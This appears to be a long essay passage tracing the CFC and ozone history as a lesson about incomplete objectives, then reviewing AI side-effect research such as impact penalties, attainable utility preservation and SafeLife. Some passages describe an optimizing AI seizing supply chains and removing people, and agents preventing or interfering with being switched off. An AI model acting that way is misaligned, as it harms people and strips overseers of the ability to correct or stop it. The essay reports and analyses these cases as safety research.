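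Engineers included toxicity and flammability in their requirements because they knew how earlier refrigerants had harmed people. They had a good model of human bodies and based these constraints on it. CFCs met the constraints and probably saved many people from poisoning and fire. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in aerosol cans, foams and asthma inhalers, and in most of these uses the gas eventually escaped.

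### From the kitchen to the stratosphere

The lower atmosphere removes most gases within days to a few years. Rain washes out those that dissolve in water. Hydroxyl radicals (OH) attack many of the others, usually by pulling off a hydrogen atom, and sunlight breaks up some of the rest. Midgley's compound, now called CFC-12, hardly dissolves in water, contains no hydrogen, and does not absorb the wavelengths of sunlight that reach the lower atmosphere. Winds therefore mix it around the globe and gradually carry it up into the stratosphere. An average molecule lasts about 100 years.

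A simple equation shows why this lifetime matters. If B is the amount of a gas in the air, E the amount that people emit each year, and τ its lifetime in years, then

dB/dt = E − B/τ

With constant emissions E, the amount of a gas in the air, B, rises towards Eτ, where τ is the gas's lifetime. A gas with a lifetime of one month levels off at one month's emissions, but CFC-12 accumulates until the air holds a century's worth, 1,200 times as much. If emissions stop, a fraction e^(−t/τ) remains after t years, so 61% of the CFC-12 is still there after half a century.

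Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground. High in this layer, CFC-12 meets short-wave ultraviolet light energetic enough to split off a chlorine atom:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

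Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end and can react again. It may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that does not react with ozone, such as hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂).

Over Antarctica a further process makes the damage much worse. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas:

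HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone rapidly. This creates the ozone hole, a region of extremely low ozone that opens every year. Where ozone is depleted, more ultraviolet light gets through, which raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations body that serves the ozone treaties.

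### When could anyone have known?

The French physicists Charles Fabry and Henri Buisson showed in 1913 that the upper atmosphere contains ozone, so some accounts are wrong to excuse Midgley on the ground that nobody had heard of the ozone layer. But in 1928 chemists still had no theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone. Sydney Chapman published the first in 1930, and theories of destruction by catalysts, which take part in a reaction without being used up, came decades later. Nobody could measure CFCs in ordinary air until James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough detector in 1957.

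Lovelock used his detector on a voyage across the Atlantic in the early 1970s and found a CFC wherever he looked, in amounts that suggested nearly all that industry had ever released was still in the air. He saw no hazard in this. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually destroy the molecules. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, published in *Nature* in 1974, they estimated that CFCs could stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and reach 10 to 30 times their concentration at the time. They also explained how CFCs would release chlorine and destroy ozone.

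The harm was therefore unforeseeable, or very nearly so, when Midgley chose the compound. It became discoverable at some point between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, and two chemists discovered it soon after. For some years afterwards, the industry behaved much as it had over lead. DuPont, by then the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, which was roughly what Kehoe had offered in 1925. The company did not announce a full phase-out until 1988.

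With CFCs, different people controlled the evidence, because university and government scientists did much of the research. In 1985 a British team reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which existing models had failed to predict because they left out the reactions on cloud particles. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Every country later ratified it.

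Luck also limited the harm. The requirements of 1928 did not rule out using bromine compounds in place of CFCs, and atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause.

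### The ozone layer in 2026

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that these include hydrochlorofluorocarbons, early replacements for CFCs that also deplete ozone. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced them do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate.

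The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which the US agency NOAA publishes online, confirmed that amounts of controlled substances in the air were still falling. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due in full at the end of the year, also covers how injecting aerosols into the stratosphere, a proposed way of cooling the planet, would affect ozone. This time, scientists are studying the side effect before anyone has used the technology on a large scale.

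Recovery may take longer than the 2022 edition projected. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their findings that emissions have reached about 3.6%, that use of these raw materials rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The 2022 assessment gives a much earlier date for the same regions, 2040, probably because that date is for ozone, while 2073 is for chlorine and bromine, which can take longer to return to their 1980 levels.

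The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 4* (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

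### What a human-blind designer would have done

The systematic review on blood lead describes CFCs as "the same error" as leaded petrol, meaning that society adopted a promising technology without heeding its possible consequences. Industry did spread both products hastily, but the failures happened at different stages. To prevent harm from a product, somebody has to predict its physical effects, recognise that those effects are bad for people, and then act. Nobody could predict the effect of CFCs, whereas people predicted that workers would breathe in poisonous lead, understood that it would harm them, and continued anyway.

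If Midgley's team had asked a human-blind design tool in 1921 for the cheapest additive that prevents knock without damaging the engine, the tool might well have proposed tetraethyl lead, along with the two chemicals that carry the lead out through the exhaust. It would have had no medical literature on lead, and it could not have learned from the deaths at Dayton and Bayway unless someone had told it to count the loss of workers against an additive. Midgley had all of this information, and he had been ill himself.

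He went ahead anyway, so a warning from the tool might have changed nothing. This makes leaded petrol weaker evidence against human-blind systems than it first appears, but only because lead was already well known to be poisonous, including at General Motors. For a compound that no doctor had ever encountered, a designer that understood human bodies might be the only possible source of a warning.

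The lead case also partly supports Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about manipulation. Midgley's demonstration, the name "Ethyl" and Kehoe's reassurances all worked because the people behind them understood their audiences. A human-blind tool would have printed the full formula, including the lead. If the request had mentioned only engines and cost, the tool would also have ignored patents, and its ranking might have included ethanol, one of the alternatives that the industry later denied having. An AI system that understood people and pursued the company's profits could have conducted Kehoe's defence for him. But the company's human staff did this without AI, and the company would have had the same staff if a human-blind tool had designed the additive.

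A human-blind tool asked only for an efficient refrigerant would probably have stayed with something like ammonia. Leaks would have gone on killing people, but the ozone layer would have been safer. If the engineers had added Frigidaire's requirements in a form the tool could apply, it might have arrived at CFCs, as Midgley did. A tool with a detailed model of human beings would have been no more likely to reject CFCs, because the missing knowledge was about chlorine and sunlight some 20 kilometres above the ground.

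A system much better at chemistry than anyone alive in 1928 could perhaps have worked out the chlorine cycle from first principles. Not knowing about people would not have made the calculation harder, but the system would have needed a reason to do it. A simulator built to score refrigerants models the inside of a cooling machine, so what happens to the gas after a leak does not affect the score. Molina and Rowland studied what happened to the escaped gas out of scientific curiosity, and they knew at once that the result was an emergency because they knew what ultraviolet light does to living things. A human-blind system could have made the same prediction about ozone and had no reason to report it.

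## Safety constraints that leave something out

Midgley's team required a refrigerant that would neither poison people nor burn, but their requirements did not cover the ozone layer. If a worse value of a property missing from a specification allows better performance, an optimizer will move towards worse values for as long as performance keeps improving. Leaving out such a property is therefore riskier than it would be if its value were likely to turn out about average.

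### A blend of three fluids

Suppose an engineer wants to blend a refrigerant from three ingredients, with these invented scores:

| Ingredient | Cooling | Flammability | Persistence in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A blend's scores are the averages of its ingredients' scores, weighted by their shares. The engineer asks for as much cooling as possible, limits flammability to 3 and forgets about persistence. If a and b are the shares of A and B, and C makes up the rest, then

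cooling = 5 + 5a + 3b

flammability = 1 + 8a

persistence = 1 − a + 8b

The flammability limit keeps A to 25% of the blend. B should fill the other 75%, because it cools better than the mild ingredient C and is no more flammable. The resulting blend has a cooling score of 8.5 and a persistence score of 6.75. Each percentage point of C replaced with B adds 0.03 to cooling and 0.08 to persistence. The optimizer counts only the gain in cooling, so it replaces all of C.

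If the engineer remembers persistence and limits it to 2, the best blend becomes 25% A, about 16% B and 59% C. Its cooling score is about 6.7, which is 1.8 points lower than without the limit. An engineer who saw only the first answer would have no sign that a much milder blend was available.

C's absence from the first blend follows from a general result in linear programming, the branch of mathematics that covers problems of this kind. There is always a best blend with no more ingredients than there are limits, counting the rule that the shares add up to 100% as a limit. When the only other limit is on flammability, two ingredients are enough, and they would still be enough if the engineer had offered a hundred, however mild the other 98 were.

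Forgetting a property isn't always harmful; it depends on whether that property trades off against performance. If B and C swapped their persistence scores, the engineer's first request would produce a blend with a persistence of only 0.75. The optimizer doesn't select for persistence itself. Pure B is the most persistent blend, but it isn't chosen because it cools less well than the mixture with A.

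There are reasons to expect such trade-offs in engineering. A refrigerant stable enough to last for years in a machine is likely to persist long after it leaks. Engineers also tend to have already made the improvements that have no downside, so further gains usually make something else worse.

### Extreme values and modest targets

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

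*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, replies that the claim is not obvious when the target is an ordinary value. An AI that has to make as many widgets as possible would benefit from dominating the world's widget industry, but one that has to make 15 could use an efficient version of the usual method and leave everything else alone.

In the blend example, the engineer could ask for a cooling score of 6.7 instead of the highest possible score. This removes the pressure towards B without adding any towards C. Blends that meet the request and the flammability limit have persistence scores from 1.95 to about 5.5, and the system does not favour the lower scores. A modest target therefore leaves the forgotten property to chance, which is better than an optimizer making it worse.

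The post goes on to argue that even a modest target can create pressure towards extremes. Suppose an AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. If random events affect production, the expected score is

−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The AI can bring the second term to zero by making 15 widgets on average. After that, it can improve its score only by reducing the variance, and a variance close to zero is itself an extreme value. To get the variance that low, the AI might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove any people who could get in the way.

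That scenario requires an agent, but the same formula suggests a less dramatic problem with a design tool. If an engineer asks for a fluid whose cooling stays as close as possible to a target for 30 years, the tool will favour one that hardly decomposes, so a target that looked moderate leads to a persistent fluid.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's claim and work out when it holds. They describe the world by L attributes that people care about, and people's utility U increases with each one. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0 for a state of the world s, prevents all the attributes from rising at once. C also increases with each attribute, so lowering one always frees resources for another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

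People give a robot an objective that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. The robot gradually changes the world until the objective is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

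This might be tolerable if the floors were high, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. For any level of utility u, however low, the robot will eventually push utility below u if two conditions hold. First, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. If the robot's objective never approaches a limit, utility may recover for a while, but it will keep falling back below u.

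To see why, consider the feasible state that the robot's objective ranks highest among those at least as good as u. Compactness guarantees that one exists. Lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state slightly and raising a mentioned one gives another feasible state, which the robot ranks higher. This new state must be worse than u, since otherwise it would have been the highest-ranked state to begin with. The same is true of every state that scores at least as high as the new one, so the robot will end up worse than u as it moves toward the highest available score.

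Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact for some u, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the end while utility keeps returning to at least u.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 3 each, that diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and that none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 18.8. As the system shifts resources, all four reach 5 and utility peaks at 20. The system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, when utility is about 14.1. A short trial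 would have made the system look like an improvement.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the robot can always trade an unmentioned attribute for a mentioned one. Chemistry does not guarantee this. A fluid's toxicity may have little to do with its efficiency, in which case the search leaves toxicity to chance. The theorem also describes what happens if optimization continues to the end, but not how much optimization is too much. A design tool that picks the best of 27 known fluids may stop long before that point.

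A robot with a perfect model of humans would do the same damage if it pursued the same incomplete objective, because the result does not depend on what the robot knows. But developers could ask that robot to work out which attributes are missing, which they cannot ask of a human-blind system.

### Revising the objective

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any increase in its objective would then be a real gain for people. They concede that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

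The other is to revise the objective. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a careless robot might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. In the worst case, people would do best to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices unmentioned attributes only as far as this helps the mentioned ones. They then define the sensitivity of attribute i as

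(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. If people include the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the objective, small improvements in the objective also improve utility. As the robot uses up an attribute that the objective leaves out, people care more about what remains of it, until they need to add it to the objective.

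The robot must also work slowly enough that the world doesn't change too much between checks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with other work on limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of a bad objective. If people combine both remedies and choose the right attributes each time, they can in theory reach the best possible state.

To revise the objective for the blend, people would run the search, measure how long the resulting blend persists, add a limit and run the search again. This works only if somebody thinks to measure persistence. In the model, people see the whole state of the world at every check and know which attributes matter most. But a check on CFCs before Lovelock built his detector would have found nothing wrong. Revising the objective also does not remove the CFC-12 already released under the old one.

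### The successors to CFCs

The refrigerant industry has in effect been revising its objective for almost a century. Each new family of refrigerants met the main requirement that the previous one had failed.

| Fluids | Harm that they reduced or avoided | Harm that remained or appeared |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Poisoning and fire | Ozone depletion |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons | Much of the ozone depletion | Some ozone depletion |
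| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Ozone depletion | Global warming |
| HFO-1234yf, now common in cars | Most of the warming | Pollution by trifluoroacetic acid |

In December 2020 the United States passed a law to reduce the production and import of HFCs, as Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026) recounts. Carmakers were already replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf, which has a double bond between two carbon atoms. Radicals in the air quickly attack this bond, so the gas has little time to trap heat. Limits on warming therefore favour a molecule that breaks down quickly, but they do not cover what it turns into.

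One breakdown product is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very long-lasting compound in the PFAS group of fluorinated substances, often called "forever chemicals". Rayne Holland and colleagues at the University of Bristol and elsewhere modelled how both car refrigerants break down in the atmosphere. They found that HFO-1234yf may already generate three quarters as much TFA worldwide as HFC-134a, although emissions of HFC-134a are about 22 times higher, according to Technology Networks' *“Climate-Friendly” Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe*. HFO-1234yf would then produce roughly 16 times as much TFA for the same amount emitted.

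That estimate assumes that HFC-134a yields little TFA, which is uncertain. But even when the team assumed the highest plausible yield, the newer fluid deposited up to 3.6 times as much TFA as HFC-134a over parts of Europe.

How much harm this does is less clear. In June 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, as The Straits Times' *‘Forever chemical’ TFA toxic for human reproduction, says EU agency* reports. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2026) has also lowered the amount it considers safe in the diet. But a hazard classification describes what a substance can do at some dose, which may be far above what people currently absorb. TFA also comes from some pesticides, so refrigerants cause only part of the exposure.

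A designer would have needed to know that the fluid turns into TFA and that TFA might be harmful to limit this pollution in advance. A chemical simulator with no information about people could supply the first fact. The second comes from toxicology, and the European committee reached its conclusion about nine years after HFO-1234yf became standard in new cars.

Regulators and companies are now arguing about which requirements to add. In November 2026 another committee of the European Chemicals Agency supported a ban on PFAS as a group, with exemptions for particular uses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), the final list of exemptions has not been settled. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) describes intense lobbying over European legislation expected in early 2027.

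An industry association has argued that Europe should build on its existing rules for fluorinated gases and do more to prevent leaks, according to Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026). The chemical company Chemours has backed carmakers' requests for a longer transition, according to Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026). In its statement *DUH entlarvt Falschaussagen der Chemieindustrie zur Beschränkung von PFAS*, the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe rejects the industry's complaint of double regulation and says that no rule yet covers 40,000 tonnes of refrigerants a year.

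In May 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency raised the global warming potential limit for new supermarket refrigeration systems to 1,400 until 2032, from 150 or 300 under the earlier rule. Mondaq reports that the agency expects the changes to save $976 million in engineering costs. *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026) reports that several states and an environmental group have sued. *SPAN Launches Refrigerant Working Group to Advance Science-Based PFAS Policies* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an American industry network opposes treating refrigerants broadly as PFAS and points out that the agency has not classified most of them that way.

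A human-blind system might recommend a different fluid under European rules than under American rules, and it could not help anyone decide which rules protect people better. The legal definitions would also matter a great deal. If the rules ban PFAS, the system will still consider molecules just outside the definition, and such a molecule may break down into the same acid as a banned one.

This history is only moderate evidence for the omitted-variable argument. People remember the properties that caused trouble and forget the thousands that nobody mentioned and that did no harm. Each revision of the requirements also reduced the harm that had prompted it. Human chemists made all these choices, so knowing about people did not prevent the omissions. A system that does not know people exist would be prone to the same omissions, and also to missing problems that no chemist has to write down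 because any chemist would notice them.

Some manufacturers are now giving up fluorinated refrigerants altogether. Business Today's *Europe in record heatwave grip but EU is rewriting the future* describes a European shift towards carbon dioxide and propane, one of the flammable fluids that CFCs replaced.

### What engineering codes cover

Engineers who use propane today have detailed rules for handling it, which engineers in the 1920s largely lacked. One possible reply to the whole argument is therefore that nobody writes a specification from nothing, because building codes and product standards already contain the lessons of many accidents. For example, a boiler explosion in 1905 destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules soon afterwards, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915.

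Safety codes suit human-blind systems well because a system can satisfy them without any information about bodies. The people who write a boiler code know what an explosion does to people, but they write down pressures, thicknesses and valve sizes. If an engineer attached the relevant refrigerant standards to every request, the system could no longer recommend ammonia for a bedroom air conditioner just because nobody had mentioned toxicity. Codes would probably prevent most of the careless omissions that make human-blind systems look absurd.

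They are much weaker for designs unlike those that people have built. Suppose that a hazard occurs in a fraction q of designs. After people have built N designs, the probability that at least one has revealed the hazard is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a hazard, 5,000 designs will reveal it with a probability of more than 99%. If the hazard occurs only in a kind of design that nobody has built, that chance is zero, and even centuries of experience will not reveal it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was far more slender than earlier suspension bridges. Its engineers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but in November 1940 a wind of about 40 miles per hour made the deck twist until it collapsed. Their calculations had left out how a light, flexible deck interacts with moving air, which had mattered less for heavier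 bridges.

An optimizer with few preconceptions is especially likely to propose unfamiliar designs, since finding them is a large part of its value. A safety code that permits whatever it does not forbid can let through a new molecule with an unknown hazard, while a code that permits only substances experts have already assessed keeps the molecule out until they assess it. Exposure limits for refrigerants already work partly this way. Requiring assessment first protects people from new hazards as long as the experts test for the right ones, but it gives up much of the speed that an AI designer was supposed to bring.

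Codes also record sudden accidents better than slow harm. An investigator can trace an explosion to a boiler within weeks, but tracing the effects of lead in petrol took decades. Frigidaire's requirements for a new refrigerant were a short list of lessons from accidents, and CFCs satisfied them. Some rules rely on the reader's judgement, such as those that require "adequate" ventilation. Somebody has to replace that word with a number for a human-blind system.

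Finally, codes change when designs do. Many refrigerants with low warming potential, including HFO-1234yf, fall into a class called A2L, meaning they have low toxicity and burn only weakly. *PFAS Rules and A2L Building Codes Continue to Evolve* (Turpin, 2026) describes an American industry that has to follow changing building codes for these fluids as well as state rules on PFAS. Code writers have to decide how much fire risk to accept for the sake of the climate. A system with no account of what fire and warming do to people can apply their decision but cannot make it for them.

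### Putting safety first

An engineer can combine safety with performance in a single score or treat safety as a condition that must be met first. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a weighted sum is unsuitable when people would not accept trading one objective for another. They are writing about general-purpose AI systems, and one of their examples is that a helpful answer should not excuse a violation of privacy.

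The blend shows the same problem. If the engineer replaces the flammability limit with a penalty of 0.2 points for each point of flammability, A scores 8.2, B scores 7.8 and C scores 4.8. The best choice is then pure A, which has the highest possible flammability, because its better cooling outweighs the penalty. A firm limit of 3 rules out pure A, however well it cools.

But a firm limit also permits any danger below it, and the optimizer will go all the way to the limit whenever that improves cooling. Both of the earlier optimal blends have a flammability of exactly 3, and the second also has a persistence of exactly 2. A cautious engineer might have stayed well inside these limits out of habit. The optimizer won't, so any margin for error has to be built into the limit itself.

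Ranking objectives does not help with a property that nobody has listed. Zhou and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding out, before any ranking, which objectives apply, which should be firm constraints and whose interests count. They want AI systems to ask for clarification or pass the decision to a person when this is unclear. Drexler's interface could do this when two requirements conflict, but it would have no reason to ask about persistence if nobody had listed it.

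Stricter safety requirements can make the omission more harmful. Suppose the engineer tells the system to make flammability as low as possible before considering cooling. The system removes A completely. B and C are equally hard to ignite, so it chooses between them by cooling and returns pure B. Flammability falls from 3 to 1, but persistence rises from 6.75 to 9, the worst value of any possible blend. Something similar happened with CFCs.

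A design tool could reduce this risk without any information about people. It could return several very different designs that perform almost as well as the best one. If the engineer accepts 10% less cooling than the first blend provides, persistence can fall from 6.75 to about 4.5 within the same flammability limit. The tool could include the less persistent blend in its list, but someone would still have to measure persistence to know to choose it.

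## Limiting side effects without a model of people

An engineer would not need to remember persistence, or any other property, if a system provided the cooling and otherwise left the world alone. A side effect is a change that a design or plan causes but its objective does not measure. Several research groups have tried to define the size of a side effect without referring to people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant list this work among the kinds of safety research that need no model of humans, and ask for more of it. They add that such measures make the most sense for agents that act directly in the world, which will probably need a model of humans anyway.

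### Penalties and baselines

The usual method subtracts an impact penalty from the objective:

score = f − λ · d(s, s′)

Here f is the objective, s is the state of the world after the system acts, and s′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures the distance between the two states. The weight λ sets how much the system must gain on its objective to justify each unit of change. Most published proposals have this form, according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021).

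Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban. A robot crossing a room can save a little time by walking into a vase, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible change would forbid both. A penalty can stop the first robot from breaking the vase, because the time saved is worth little, and still let the second break the eggs.

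The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the system compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop clocks and to prevent other people from changing anything. An alternative baseline is the world in which the system never acted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after collecting its reward the robot puts the vase back on the belt to restore that outcome.

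A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized only once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects, because a vase the robot puts on the belt is still whole one step later. The researchers therefore simulate the future with and without the action and compare the two.

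For a design tool, the natural baseline is the world in which nobody builds the design. But Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is not always safe, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Likewise, going without a new refrigerant is not safe if the old ones are poisoning people in their kitchens. Keeping those people alive is one of the changes a better fluid makes, and a penalty on all physical change would lower the fluid's score for it.

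### Two measures of lost options

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts the states that an agent can no longer reach. They first define R(s; x) as the reachability of state x from state s. If the agent needs N steps to get from s to x by the best route, then R = γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The distance from the baseline is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

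d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room contains vases, each either whole or broken, that the agent can break but not mend. With γ = 1, breaking one vase puts half of the room's possible states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

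Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could still collect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

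penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this by the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the goals, multiplies the result by λ and subtracts it from its reward. Turner and colleagues expect designers to make mistakes in the objective and correct them later. That correction won't help if the agent has already destroyed something the corrected objective requires. Nobody knows what that objective will be, but an action such as wrecking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

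AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and the designers want that to count as impact.

### Experiments on small boards

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures on gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it, but doing so did not change how quickly the agent could reach its goal. Another contained the vase on the belt. In the third, a box blocked the way, and taking the shortest route meant pushing the box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

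Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with eight weights tried for each penalty and results averaged over 20 runs. On the box board, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one, agents without a penalty scored 0. Agents with the earlier measure also scored 0, because they received the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction. Agents with either of the newer measures scored close to 1. These two measures made the agent take the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but they worked on all three boards with the stepwise baseline.

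Turner and colleagues tested agents on five boards, using 30 random goals. An agent with the full version of AUP behaved as intended on all five boards, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an ordinary learning agent. The researchers expected relative reachability to do as well as AUP if it used the same baseline and also counted gains. The successful agent had a perfect model of each board, and a version that learned without one interfered with the off-switch.

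On one board, a person paces back and forth in the agent's way. The ordinary agent bumps into the person, which removes them from the board. The AUP agent avoids the person, although neither its objective nor its random goals identify anything as a person. This is the best experimental evidence that a system can be careful around people without knowing what they are. But the board has very few objects, so removing the person changes a large part of it, whereas one person would be a tiny part of the state in a realistic simulator.

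### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test. Its boards follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive, so small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Damaging the fragile green patterns nearby does not affect its reward, but the researchers measure that damage.

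They tried a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. These are the results for removing patterns on boards that also produce new yellow cells at random:

| Weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1% |

At a weight of 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns also rose from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the original board. In a separate navigation task, agents finished 6.7% of levels at a weight of only 0.1, down from 64%, and the damage did not fall.

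AUP did much better. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from images of random exploration. When the agent had to create patterns on boards with random growth, it earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. On an easier creation task, it caused 28% of the side effects. The results were weaker on the other two tasks. The agent caused about three quarters of the side effects when it had to remove patterns, and 63% on more crowded boards, where it also earned less reward.

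A careful agent can therefore be as productive as a careless one, at least while both are still imperfect at the task. The reason the method works is less clear. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised the researchers. When they raised the weight high enough, the agent stopped moving.

Later work has focused on whether an agent can undo its actions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is a learned estimate of how reversible an action is. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested a rollback method of this kind and several methods that learn to reset the environment or respect safety limits. As the environment became less reversible, agents using any of these methods got stuck in a state they could not leave, while agents that could restart from the beginning kept learning. This failure did not occur in a reversible environment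 with the same geometry. A system that designs chemicals cannot restart the atmosphere, so it would have to learn about irreversible harm in a simulator.

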